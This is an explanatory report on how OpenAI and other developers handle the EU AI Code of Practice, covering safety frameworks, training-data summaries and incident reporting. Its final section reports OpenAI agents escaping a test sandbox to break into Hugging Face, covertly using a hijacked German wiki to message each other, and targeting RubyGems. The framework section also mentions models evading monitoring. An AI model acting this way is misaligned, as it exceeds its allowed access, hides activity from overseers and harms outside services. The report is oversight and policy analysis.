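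The code requires the company to keep a register of every device that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and transit, check at least every six months who has access, and run models in isolated environments. The company may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. A model less capable than one already available for download is exempt.

OpenAI's framework listed similar measures, including encryption, multi-factor authentication, strict limits on access, round-the-clock monitoring and audits by outside firms. OpenAI required these for models at the High level, whereas the code's measures apply to every non-exempt model with systemic risk. The framework also referred only generally to external and internal adversaries, without specifying how strong an attacker OpenAI meant to withstand. Overall, though, a well-run company had less to change to meet this part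 of the code than any other.

### The report to the AI Office

By 1 September, the company must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report on Heron, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may send the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for going ahead.

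The report has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. It contains all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each test, so the AI Office does not have to rely on examples the company selected. It describes how the company intends to develop Heron over the next six months, and covers developments that could change the risks more widely, such as a new architecture that makes training much cheaper.

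The company must update the report when something undermines its reasoning. If the cause is a deliberate change to Heron, through further training or new tools, the company has to finish the assessment before releasing the change. This partly answers a complaint by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. Fortune quoted him as saying that OpenAI's revised framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

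OpenAI already wrote internal reports on the capabilities of its most important models and, where needed, on their safeguards. It sent these to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The Future of Life Institute compared the framework with the code later in 2025 and found no written requirement to notify any outside body if a model exceeded OpenAI's own threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI therefore had most of the information for a Model Report, but no duty to show it to a regulator.

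### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 of the chapter requires the company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving the board assurance that it is adequate. The company must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The code describes one arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management, the heads of research or product manage the risks, and at least one other executive, who runs neither, monitors them. An audit function reports to the board on whether the arrangement works.

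OpenAI already had some of the oversight the code describes. The Safety and Security Committee of its board could reverse decisions, and the Safety Advisory Group made recommendations on each major release. But OpenAI's leadership appointed the group's members and could decide without it. The framework did not name an executive independent of research and product, or anyone whose job was to assure the board that the whole process worked. Its outside audits covered only security. This arrangement may still comply with the code, which lets companies divide the responsibilities differently, but OpenAI would have to show that it was suitable.

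Companies had reason to be unsure what this commitment requires. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published more than a year after OpenAI signed, concentrates on the division of responsibilities because that was where clarification was most needed.

The same commitment requires a "healthy risk culture", and one suggested sign of this is a published whistleblower policy. According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index, OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published one.

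### Serious incidents

After release, the company has to look out for serious incidents, in press and police reports as well as in its own data. The deadline for a first report to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, depends on the harm:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
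| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, or was reasonably likely to have been involved. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a late report. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, including a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the resolution. The company must keep its records for at least five years.

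Suppose the company learns on 3 November that attackers used Heron to destroy a power grid's control system. Its first report is due by 5 November and an update by 3 December. If it resolves the incident on 1 February, the final report is due by 2 April. It can send the first report before it knows the cause, and the code states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

OpenAI had on-call staff for security incidents and regularly published reports on people who misused its products, choosing which cases to publish and when. Its framework set no deadline for reporting an incident to a public authority. The Act already required reports "without undue delay", so signing added only a fixed deadline in days.

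### What the public gets to see

Most of what the code requires never becomes public. The AI Office automatically receives the full framework, the Model Report and incident reports, and it can request the documentation form. The law protects the confidentiality of all these documents.

OpenAI must publish summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. It must also publish details of its web crawlers, and contact points for rightsholders and for companies using its models. The code encourages but does not require it to publish a summary of its copyright policy. The Act also requires a public training summary, and OpenAI's record on that requirement dates from after it signed the code.

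OpenAI had already promised to publish about as much as the code requires. For major releases, its framework committed it to publishing the scope of its tests, its results for each Tracked Category and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. Readers of its system cards might therefore notice little difference after it signed. The most likely exception is manipulation. OpenAI no longer tracked it and so had not promised to report on it, but a summary of a Model Report ought to cover it.

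This makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well any signatory follows the code. A journalist can learn from a system card whether the company tested for a risk, but only the AI Office can see the random examples, the safety margins and the full justification. The main independent check comes from outside evaluators, who may publish their findings.

### Testing the word "pioneered"

OpenAI's claim means both that it already did what the code requires and that it did so before others. The table covers only the first.

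| Part of the code | OpenAI in July 2025 | What the code added | Already in place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation form | System cards on abilities and tests | Size, computation, energy and data records for authorities | Partly |
| Copyright | A crawler that websites could block | A single policy, more kinds of opt-out, a complaints procedure | Little |
| Safety framework | Preparedness Framework since 2023 | Forecasts, yearly check on adherence, full copy for the AI Office | Mostly |
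| Three named risks other than manipulation | Tracked in part | Measurable levels for the whole of each risk | Mostly |
| Harmful manipulation | Dropped in April 2025 | Full assessment, levels and a release decision | No |
| Outside evaluators | Used when OpenAI saw a need | Required unless an exception applies | Partly |
| Security of weights | Detailed controls for High models | A stated class of attacker, wider coverage | Mostly |
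| Model Report | Internal reports and public system cards | Unredacted report to a regulator, with updates | Partly |
| Responsibilities | Board committee, advisory group, whistleblower policy | Independent monitoring and assurance to the board | Mostly |
| Incident reporting | Public reports on misuse, at its own discretion | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Little |

OpenAI wrote that signing reinforced "many" of its measures. That claim is fair for safety testing and security, but much weaker for copyright and for anything that involves reporting to an authority. OpenAI addressed neither of these in its announcement.

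OpenAI may not have been first. Elsewhere in the announcement, it described itself more modestly as "one of the first" companies to publish a comprehensive safety protocol. It also acknowledged in its framework that its capability and safeguards reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. "Pioneered" would have better suited OpenAI's tracking of persuasion, which Mowshowitz noted was missing from similar frameworks at other companies, though OpenAI had removed it from its own framework by the time it signed the code.

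## How Meta, xAI, Google and others chose

OpenAI's competitors received the same text in July 2025, three weeks before their duties began. Most of the large American developers signed the whole code, as did the French company Mistral. xAI signed only one chapter, and Meta did not sign.

| Company | Choice | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Whole code | Announced 11 July 2025, signed by 1 August |
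| Microsoft | Whole code | By 1 August 2025 |
| Mistral | Whole code | By 1 August 2025 |
| Google | Whole code, with public reservations | By 1 August 2025 |
| Anthropic | Whole code | By early August 2025 |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only | By early August 2025 |
| Meta | Refused | 18 July 2025 |

Several signatories had doubts about the rules. Mistral had voiced concerns about the legislation, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*, and OpenAI called for simpler rules for European start-ups. Within days of Meta's refusal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, indicated only that his company would probably sign, according to PPC Land (2026).

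Google had the most explicit reservations. Its *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* warns that departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could discourage AI development in Europe. The concern about approvals fits the text poorly, because signatories do not need the AI Office's consent to release a model, although finding and using outside evaluators can take weeks. The concern about trade secrets is easier to understand, since the AI Office receives unredacted reports, but the law requires it to keep them confidential. Google's reservations have no legal effect, and the Commission lists it as a signatory to the whole code, with the same commitments as OpenAI.

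xAI accepted the longest and most demanding chapter and left out the other two, which suggests that it objected to the rules on documentation and copyright. That is an inference from what it signed. It gained little legally, because those duties still apply to it.

The European Commission's list from August 2026 has 21 signatories to the whole code, plus xAI, which signed only part of it, compared with 26 companies a year earlier. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) highlighted several large companies in the first group, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, and all of them remain on the list. Meta, the best-known company to have publicly refused, is still missing, as are the important Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot.

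### Pressure from European companies and Washington

In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and TotalEnergies, sent a letter asking the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. They argued that the Act's complexity was damaging Europe's competitiveness. ITPro also counts Google and Meta among the companies that made this request. This is doubtful, because Meta's statement describes the letter as the work of European businesses whose concerns it shares, and *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (Chatham House, 2025) attributes it to the chief executives of leading European companies.

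The companies had support from Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, who had written in a 2024 report for the EU that "onerous" regulation, including the AI Act, was holding back its technology sector. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said lawmakers were "very committed" to their digital rules. The Digital Omnibus later gave the letter's signers part of the delay they wanted when it postponed the rules for high-risk systems by a year or more, but it did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

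The American government was also pressing the EU. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance called for international rules that foster AI rather than strangle it. President Trump wanted the Act paused. After the EU and the United States reached a trade deal that summer, the US Commerce Secretary did not rule out further talks about what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies".

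This pressure on Brussels gave American companies political cover to refuse the code, but most of the large ones signed. According to Chatham House, many companies preferred signing to risking non-compliance or damage to their reputation. American pressure may have made it easier for Meta to refuse, but OpenAI had the same government's backing and signed.

Meta has also been slow to join a voluntary scheme in the United States. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was urging Meta to submit its models for a government review that OpenAI and Google had already joined. This suggests that Meta's reluctance to have outsiders examine its models extends beyond the EU.

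### Meta's claim of legal uncertainty

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the code. As Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reports, he wrote that the code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties" and contains measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He did not say which measures he meant. He warned that this overreach would hold back the most advanced, or "frontier", models in Europe.

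Meta announced its refusal on the same day the Commission published its guidelines for providers, before the member states had approved the code. Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* that they were not expected to approve it before 22 July. OpenAI had made its signature conditional on that approval.

Parts of the code are unclear. The safety chapter uses the word "appropriate" heavily and, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, commits signatories to "purposive interpretation". This means reading the text in light of its aim, to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company's lawyers cannot easily predict how far such a reading might extend a commitment.

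Some terms were still unsettled long after companies had signed. CEPIC's *European Commission launches stakeholder consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols* (2026) describes one example, the consultation on copyright opt-outs. Another is the commitment on who is responsible for risk inside a company. The European Commission's October 2026 report addresses how to interpret that commitment by analysing its wording, context and purpose and comparing it with practice in other safety-critical industries. The report also offers companies a checklist.

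Legal uncertainty is a fairly weak reason for refusing to sign, though. The Act still requires Meta to test its models by "state of the art" methods, and it gives much less detail about what that means than the code does. The argument is stronger in a narrower form, because a signatory makes dozens of specific promises and the AI Office can check each one. A company outside the code has to defend only its overall approach to each legal duty, which a cautious lawyer could reasonably prefer.

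Members of the European Parliament also complained about legal uncertainty, but they thought the code was too weak. Andrews reports that five of them, including Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, objected to last-minute changes that removed elements of public transparency and weakened the assessment of risks. Their colleague Axel Voss wrote that the group thought the code narrowed the scope of the Act. They also asked why most providers had reportedly received the full final draft when Parliament had not been consulted on such significant changes.

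### Meta's claim that the code exceeds the Act

In a press release quoted by Andrews, Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, a technology lobby group, argued, like Meta, that the code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the Act. He acknowledged that the drafters had streamlined the safety measures, but said the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had become worse.

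Comparing the code with Articles 53 and 55 gives a mixed result.

| Measure in the code | Corresponding duty in the Act | Does the code add something? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators by default | Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods | Yes, the Act does not require outsiders |
| Assigned risk responsibilities, resources and a healthy risk culture | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Yes, the articles do not cover internal organisation |
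| Complaints procedure for rightsholders | Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes |
| No crawling of persistent piracy websites | Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Probably, though it is a natural part of such a policy |
| Respect for machine-readable opt-outs | Detect and respect opt-outs | Little, apart from technical detail |
| First incident report within 2 to 15 days | Report "without undue delay" | Only the deadlines |
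| Assessment of harmful manipulation | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Only by naming a risk that every signatory must assess |

Meta's best example of the Code going beyond the Act is the requirement for independent evaluators, since a company can satisfy the Act with good in-house tests. The rules on internal responsibilities are also a good example, because they affect how a company organises itself as well as what it does with a model. The opt-out rule is a poor example. CEPIC traces it to Article 53 of the Act and the EU's 2019 copyright directive, so Meta would have to respect opt-outs even without signing the Code.

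"Far beyond the scope" is therefore an exaggeration. Most of the additions are ways to carry out duties already in the Act, and a code that only repeated the Act would have been useless to companies. The Commission responds on legal grounds that the code is voluntary and cannot add to the law. Virkkunen responded politically, saying that companies and other interested parties had helped design the code, so it was "aligned with their needs". Benifei said that model providers had won important concessions and had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

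Meta and the legislators can both be partly right, because the code can seem too demanding in one chapter or measure and too weak in another. Its testing procedures are stricter than what the Act spells out, but signatories have to publish summaries of their safety reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Commission's answer that the code is voluntary also depends on how the AI Office treats companies that have not signed. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, summarizes the Office's current expectation: a provider should have signed the code or be "complying with its three chapters another way". The law requires compliance with the Act, not with the code's chapters. If the Office did judge every company by those chapters, steps such as outside evaluation would become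 nearly compulsory, and Meta's complaint would be much stronger than it was in 2025.

### Meta's claim that the code will hold back AI in Europe

Kaplan shared the European companies' concerns and wrote that overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and stunt European companies that wanted to build on those models.

Under the code, a developer that starts looking for outside evaluators too late may have to postpone its launch or release the model in the EU later than elsewhere. But the transparency chapter should help companies that build on the models, because it entitles them to information about those models.

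Both signatories and Meta have continued to launch flagship models in Europe under the EU's rules. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers to publish a summary of the training content for each newly launched model. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* collected the summaries published on the official template by July 2026, including those for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. These summaries don't show whether Europeans got the models later than they otherwise would have.

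The possible loss from delay is large if Google is right that AI could add 8%, or €1.4 trillion, a year to Europe's economy by 2034. That figure is for AI in general, not the effect of the code. The claim also has little to do with whether Meta should sign, because most of the burden comes from the Act, which Meta has to obey either way, and a company that thought one of the code's measures too slow could sign, withdraw later and use its own method.

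### Why Meta's position differed from OpenAI's

Google signed despite making complaints similar to Meta's, so objections to the text cannot fully explain Meta's refusal to sign. Meta has not said why it judged the drawbacks differently from its competitors. The circumstances described below are documented, but their influence on Meta's decision is inferred.

In 2025, Meta let people download the weights of its Llama models, whereas OpenAI's flagship models ran only on servers it controlled. Once weights are public, the developer cannot recall the copies, add safeguards to them or see how people use them. That makes it harder to monitor the model and report incidents as the code requires. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* describes an earlier open letter to the EU, focused on open-source AI, that Meta signed and OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic did not.

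Open weights may have influenced Meta's decision not to sign the code in 2025, but they do not explain why it still has not signed. Mistral also releases models for download, and it signed the whole code. *Life After Llama* describes how Meta has since moved away from open weights with Muse Spark, a closed flagship model that it released in April 2026 through its own app and, for selected partners, an API.

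Copyright litigation may have added to Meta's doubts, but it does not set Meta apart from the companies that signed. Authors had sued Meta in the United States for training Llama on pirated books, so it had reason to be wary of new promises about copyright. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the copyright chapter, and they have faced lawsuits over data too. The New York Times and other rightsholders were suing OpenAI over its training data, and Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments (AIAL, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

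**History with EU regulators.** Meta's dispute with the EU over AI was older and more bitter than OpenAI's. In 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Daniel Ek of Spotify publicly criticised Europe's "risk-averse, complex regulation". The same year, Meta paused its plans to train AI on Europeans' public posts after activists raised privacy concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta brought its AI assistant to Europe in March 2025, long after the American launch, and resumed the training plans only in April. By July, Meta had reason to think that cooperating with Brussels brought it little, and it had a public position against EU regulation to maintain.

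OpenAI sells subscriptions and access to its models. Its business customers have to comply with the Act themselves, and signing the code helps OpenAI reassure them. Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising on its own platforms, gave Llama away and had fewer such customers to reassure.

Meta's behaviour a year later gives some support to this last explanation. On 28 July 2026, it announced that it was signing a different EU code, on marking and labelling AI-generated content. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), the company says the decision reflects a principle it has followed since 2024, and warns against a growing array of labels that would overwhelm people. The labelling code directly affects Meta's advertising business, because some of the advertisements made with its AI tools need a label. More than 8 million advertisers were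 using those tools in early 2026, according to PPC Land.

PPC Land rightly says that Meta could consistently reject the general-purpose AI code and sign the labelling code, because they cover different duties. But signing the labelling code shows that Meta does not refuse EU codes on principle, and that it will sign one while criticising the rules behind it, as Google did in 2025. Of the four explanations, Meta's business model and its history with regulators seem the most convincing. They distinguish it from OpenAI better than copyright litigation does, and they still apply, unlike its commitment to open weights.

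### What refusal has cost Meta

No penalty against Meta under the AI Act is on record as of early December 2026. The lack of a penalty means little for the first year, because the AI Office could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. The Office has since begun to use its powers, but there is no public evidence that it has singled Meta out.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* describes two sets of questions. In the first, some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. Virkkunen said some providers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. More than 30 companies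 received the second set, which was about copyright. She said these companies had not published the form on their training data or had not answered informal questions.

Neither description mentions the code. A signatory in regular contact with the Commission might well have avoided the safety questions, which would be an indirect benefit of signing, but Virkkunen did not say so. The Commission has not named the recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) says only that they are spread across the world and that the requests are a step before any formal investigation. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received a request.

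Meta last updated its summary for Muse Spark on 8 July 2026, according to *Muse Spark* (2026) by AIAL, a research group in Dublin. When Maynard compared the companies that month, Meta and OpenAI had used the official template, while Anthropic and Mistral, both full signatories, had not yet done so. Anthropic and Mistral had published summaries by early August.

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives little detail. Its section on web crawling refers readers to a developer page for the names of Meta's crawlers, and gives the period of data collection as "Up to June 2026". But AIAL found similar gaps across the industry. It mostly gave the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, and no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled. The code does not cover this duty, and Meta's record on it looks much like that of the companies that signed.

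The Commission's most pointed questions known so far went to signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents involving their models. The incidents are the obvious reason for the questions, so this does not mean that the Commission treats signatories more harshly, but it does show that companies that sign can still face scrutiny after an incident.

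Meta has faced other EU measures in 2026, but under different laws. In June, the Commission ordered it to keep WhatsApp open to rival AI chatbots until an investigation ends, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). In July, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the design of Instagram and Facebook is addictive, in breach of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) adds a preliminary finding on scam advertisements, dated 3 December. The Commission opened those proceedings in April 2024, before drafting of the code began, so the case was not opened as punishment for refusing the code.

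Meta could be fined up to about $6.8 billion for a future breach. That estimate applies the Act's 3% limit to a full year of revenue at the rate of the first quarter of 2026, when Meta took in $56.3 billion. For now, refusing to sign the code probably has modest consequences. Meta has to justify its own methods to the AI Office, and it has no place in the Signatory Taskforce, the group chaired by the Office in which signatories discuss how to apply the code consistently.

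## What OpenAI has done under the code since signing

OpenAI sends most of what it produces under the code to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can judge its adherence only from the documents it publishes and the incidents that become public. OpenAI published these documents late, but they have improved. Its handling of incidents is harder to assess. Of the three that drew attention in Brussels, OpenAI reported the most serious, accounts conflict on the second, and the Commission said in September 2026 that it had no formal report on the third.

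### The missing training-data summaries

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the Act's duties for new models began. Those duties include publishing a summary of the training content. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, notes that a provider must publish this summary by the day it places the model on the EU market, both on its own website and on every public channel through which it distributes the model.

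OpenAI described its training data in one sentence of GPT-5's system card. It said it had trained the models on "diverse datasets", including public information from the internet, information obtained through partners, and information that its users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires far more detail than OpenAI's sentence, which has no sizes, dates or names. A provider must give a size range for its text, images, audio and video, and name the large public datasets it used. It must also name its crawlers, give the period in which they collected data, and summarise the top 10% of crawled domain names by the volume of content taken. It must disclose any use of customers' data or of material generated by other AI models, and explain how it respected opt-outs and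 removed illegal content.

Uuk reported concerns about GPT-5's compliance in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* as early as 15 September 2025. The fullest criticism came in December from Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of Open Future, a digital-policy think tank. Their *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) compared OpenAI's sentence with similar passages from Google and Mistral. They found that none remotely resembled what the template requires, and they saw "a concerning lack of regard" for both the code and the law. They also wrote that by signing the code, the three companies had committed to providing the summary. That is an overstatement, since none of the code's chapters deals with the summary, but the Act required the companies to provide one anyway.

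Warso and Keller suggested two reasons for the silence. The companies might have been waiting for someone else to publish first, knowing that the AI Office could not fine anyone until August 2026. Or they might have been reluctant to admit that they all train on much the same material, which is whatever public data they can get.

OpenAI had some excuse at the start, because the Commission published the template only two weeks before GPT-5 came out. Which models the duty covered was also not entirely clear. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* had warned that companies might present new versions as updates of older models, which have until August 2027 to comply. In January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, the Commission was still assessing whether the duty applied immediately to newer models.

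Neither excuse held up for long. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI still had no summaries. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, the system card's passage on training data opened with the same stock wording as GPT-5's (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI would also struggle to call GPT-5 just an update, because it later described even GPT-5.2 as a new model and "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model".

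That description comes from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), one of several summaries that OpenAI published on the official template in the summer of 2026. Three of them, set against GPT-5, show how the timing changed:

| Model | On the EU market | Date on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | None found |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 |
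| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 29 July 2026; an earlier version had the date 26 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 2 September 2026 |

The summary for GPT-5.2 is dated more than seven months after the model's release and three days before enforcement began. This fits the first of Warso and Keller's explanations well. OpenAI published the summary for GPT-6 Astra, the first of these models it released once the AI Office could fine it, a day before the model's release.

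GPT-5 itself appears to have no summary. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index of 80 summaries, includes seven from OpenAI but none for GPT-5. It doesn't list GPT-5's summary as missing either, possibly because AIAL lists GPT-5.5 with GPT-5's release date and may have treated the two as one model. It lists summaries as missing for four other OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, the video generator Sora 2 and the downloadable GPT-OSS.

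OpenAI may have a defence for Sol. It published a summary for a sister model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and AIAL accepts that one summary could cover both if Sol is built on Luna and does not differ from it significantly. But a reader cannot tell from the documents whether Sol meets those conditions.

### What the summaries contain

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is seven pages long, a real improvement on the earlier one-sentence disclosure. OpenAI ticked the highest size range for every type of data, which means more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It also disclosed that it trains on ChatGPT conversations, subject to users' settings, and on material generated by its earlier models.

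The summary is weakest on data sources, which a rightsholder would check first. The only large public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, without specifying which edition. The template calls for the most relevant domain names, but OpenAI lists kinds of website, such as patent repositories, document-sharing services and "general-interest sites", so a newspaper publisher can learn almost nothing about whether OpenAI took its articles.

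AIAL's *GPT-5.5* (2026), an assessment of the June version, gives 68% for transparency and 48% for usefulness, which AIAL converts to a C+ and a D+. The section on public datasets scored less than 8% for usefulness. All six OpenAI summaries that AIAL has graded so far received the same two grades. Most of Anthropic's received a slightly lower C for transparency and the same D+ for usefulness. The best grades went to small developers with open datasets, such as the French company Pleias.

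OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) dates the company's own crawling from roughly March 2013 to May 2026 and names GPTBot as its only crawler. But OpenAI did not exist until December 2015, and websites could not block GPTBot until 2023. Presumably someone else collected the oldest material, or OpenAI used other crawlers before GPTBot, but OpenAI does not address either possibility.

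### The copyright policy

OpenAI does not appear to have published its copyright policy or a summary of it, and the code does not require it to. Its help page for customers, *EU AI Act*, does not include the policy. The page does have a form for complaints that OpenAI has broken the copyright chapter, so OpenAI has carried out the code's measure on complaints. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, the page still had a bracketed placeholder where a link to a blog post belonged, which suggests that OpenAI finished it in a hurry.

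The training summaries describe part of the policy. OpenAI says its crawler obeys robots.txt and is not designed to get around paywalls, which matches the code. Two other points match less well. The code has companies skip websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers, but OpenAI mentions only a list of piracy markets kept by the US Trade Representative, which it uses "as a signal". The code also covers machine-readable opt-outs besides robots.txt, and OpenAI names none, though it may well respect some.

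### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, almost ten months after it signed, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the code and with SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models. OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The delay was probably less serious than it looks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is, for EU purposes, the public summary of a longer safety framework that OpenAI must give to the AI Office. The code does not always require a public summary and sets no date for one. The AI Office may have had the full document since 2025, but the public had only the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote before the code was finished.

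The new document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm than the thousands of deaths or grave injuries in the Preparedness Framework. It covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, figures that come from SB 53. If attackers used a model to shut down hospital computers and 80 patients died, the case would meet the new threshold but not the old one.

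OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each risk. Tier 1 covers models that add little to what people can already do. The higher tiers are as follows:

| Risk | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for useful flaws | Attacks well-defended critical systems through unknown flaws, without human help |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known chemical or biological threats | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
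| Loss of control | Matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection in a range of tests | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

The empty row for manipulation is the clearest gap between the code and what OpenAI has published. OpenAI now accepts manipulation as a systemic risk, and its definition includes election interference, which the Preparedness Framework would mostly leave out. But OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and says it estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three risks. It argues that monitoring a model after release often works better against manipulation than testing it beforehand.

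This argument has some merit, because an influence operation involves many accounts and messages, and investigators who watch a whole campaign can see things that a test of a single conversation would miss. But the code requires measurable levels and a decision before release, and monitoring starts too late to support that decision. OpenAI's full framework may go further than the summary, though it would be strange for OpenAI to make estimates for the AI Office that it publicly says it does not make. The Commission's leniency covered only the first year, so it no longer excuses the gap.

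OpenAI is also vaguer than the code about outside evaluators. It says it "may" seek their input, for example when a model approaches a new tier, whereas the code requires outside evaluators by default. It lists sensible security controls but does not state which attackers they are meant to withstand. One control is to run models in isolated environments with restricted outgoing connections by default, but two months later OpenAI's agents broke out of one of these environments.

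Elsewhere the document follows the code closely. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models, with exceptions similar to those in the code. It will check its framework at least once a year, draw up a plan to fix any non-adherence it finds, and publish material changes within 30 days.

The document also assigns responsibility to a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, which provides OpenAI's most capable models in the EU and whose board of directors oversees systemic risk there. This gives the AI Office a company inside the EU to deal with. OpenAI does not say whether the Irish directors could stop a release that its leaders in California wanted.

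### Three incidents and what OpenAI reported

Three incidents involving OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, became public between July and September 2026.

**Hugging Face.** In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, agents escaped their test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, as complaining that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". However, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before going public, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. OpenAI also formally reported the break-in to the AI Office.

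In the spring, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it misalignment, meaning that the models did things nobody intended. Two days later, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported, citing Reuters, that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report. Regnier would not say when OpenAI sent it.

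In May, agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent security researchers disclosed this on 11 September and said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. A week later, in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesman said that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had not submitted a formal report.

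| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring | Agents occupy the German wiki for two months |
| May | Agents target RubyGems |
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face; OpenAI informs the Commission, then the public |
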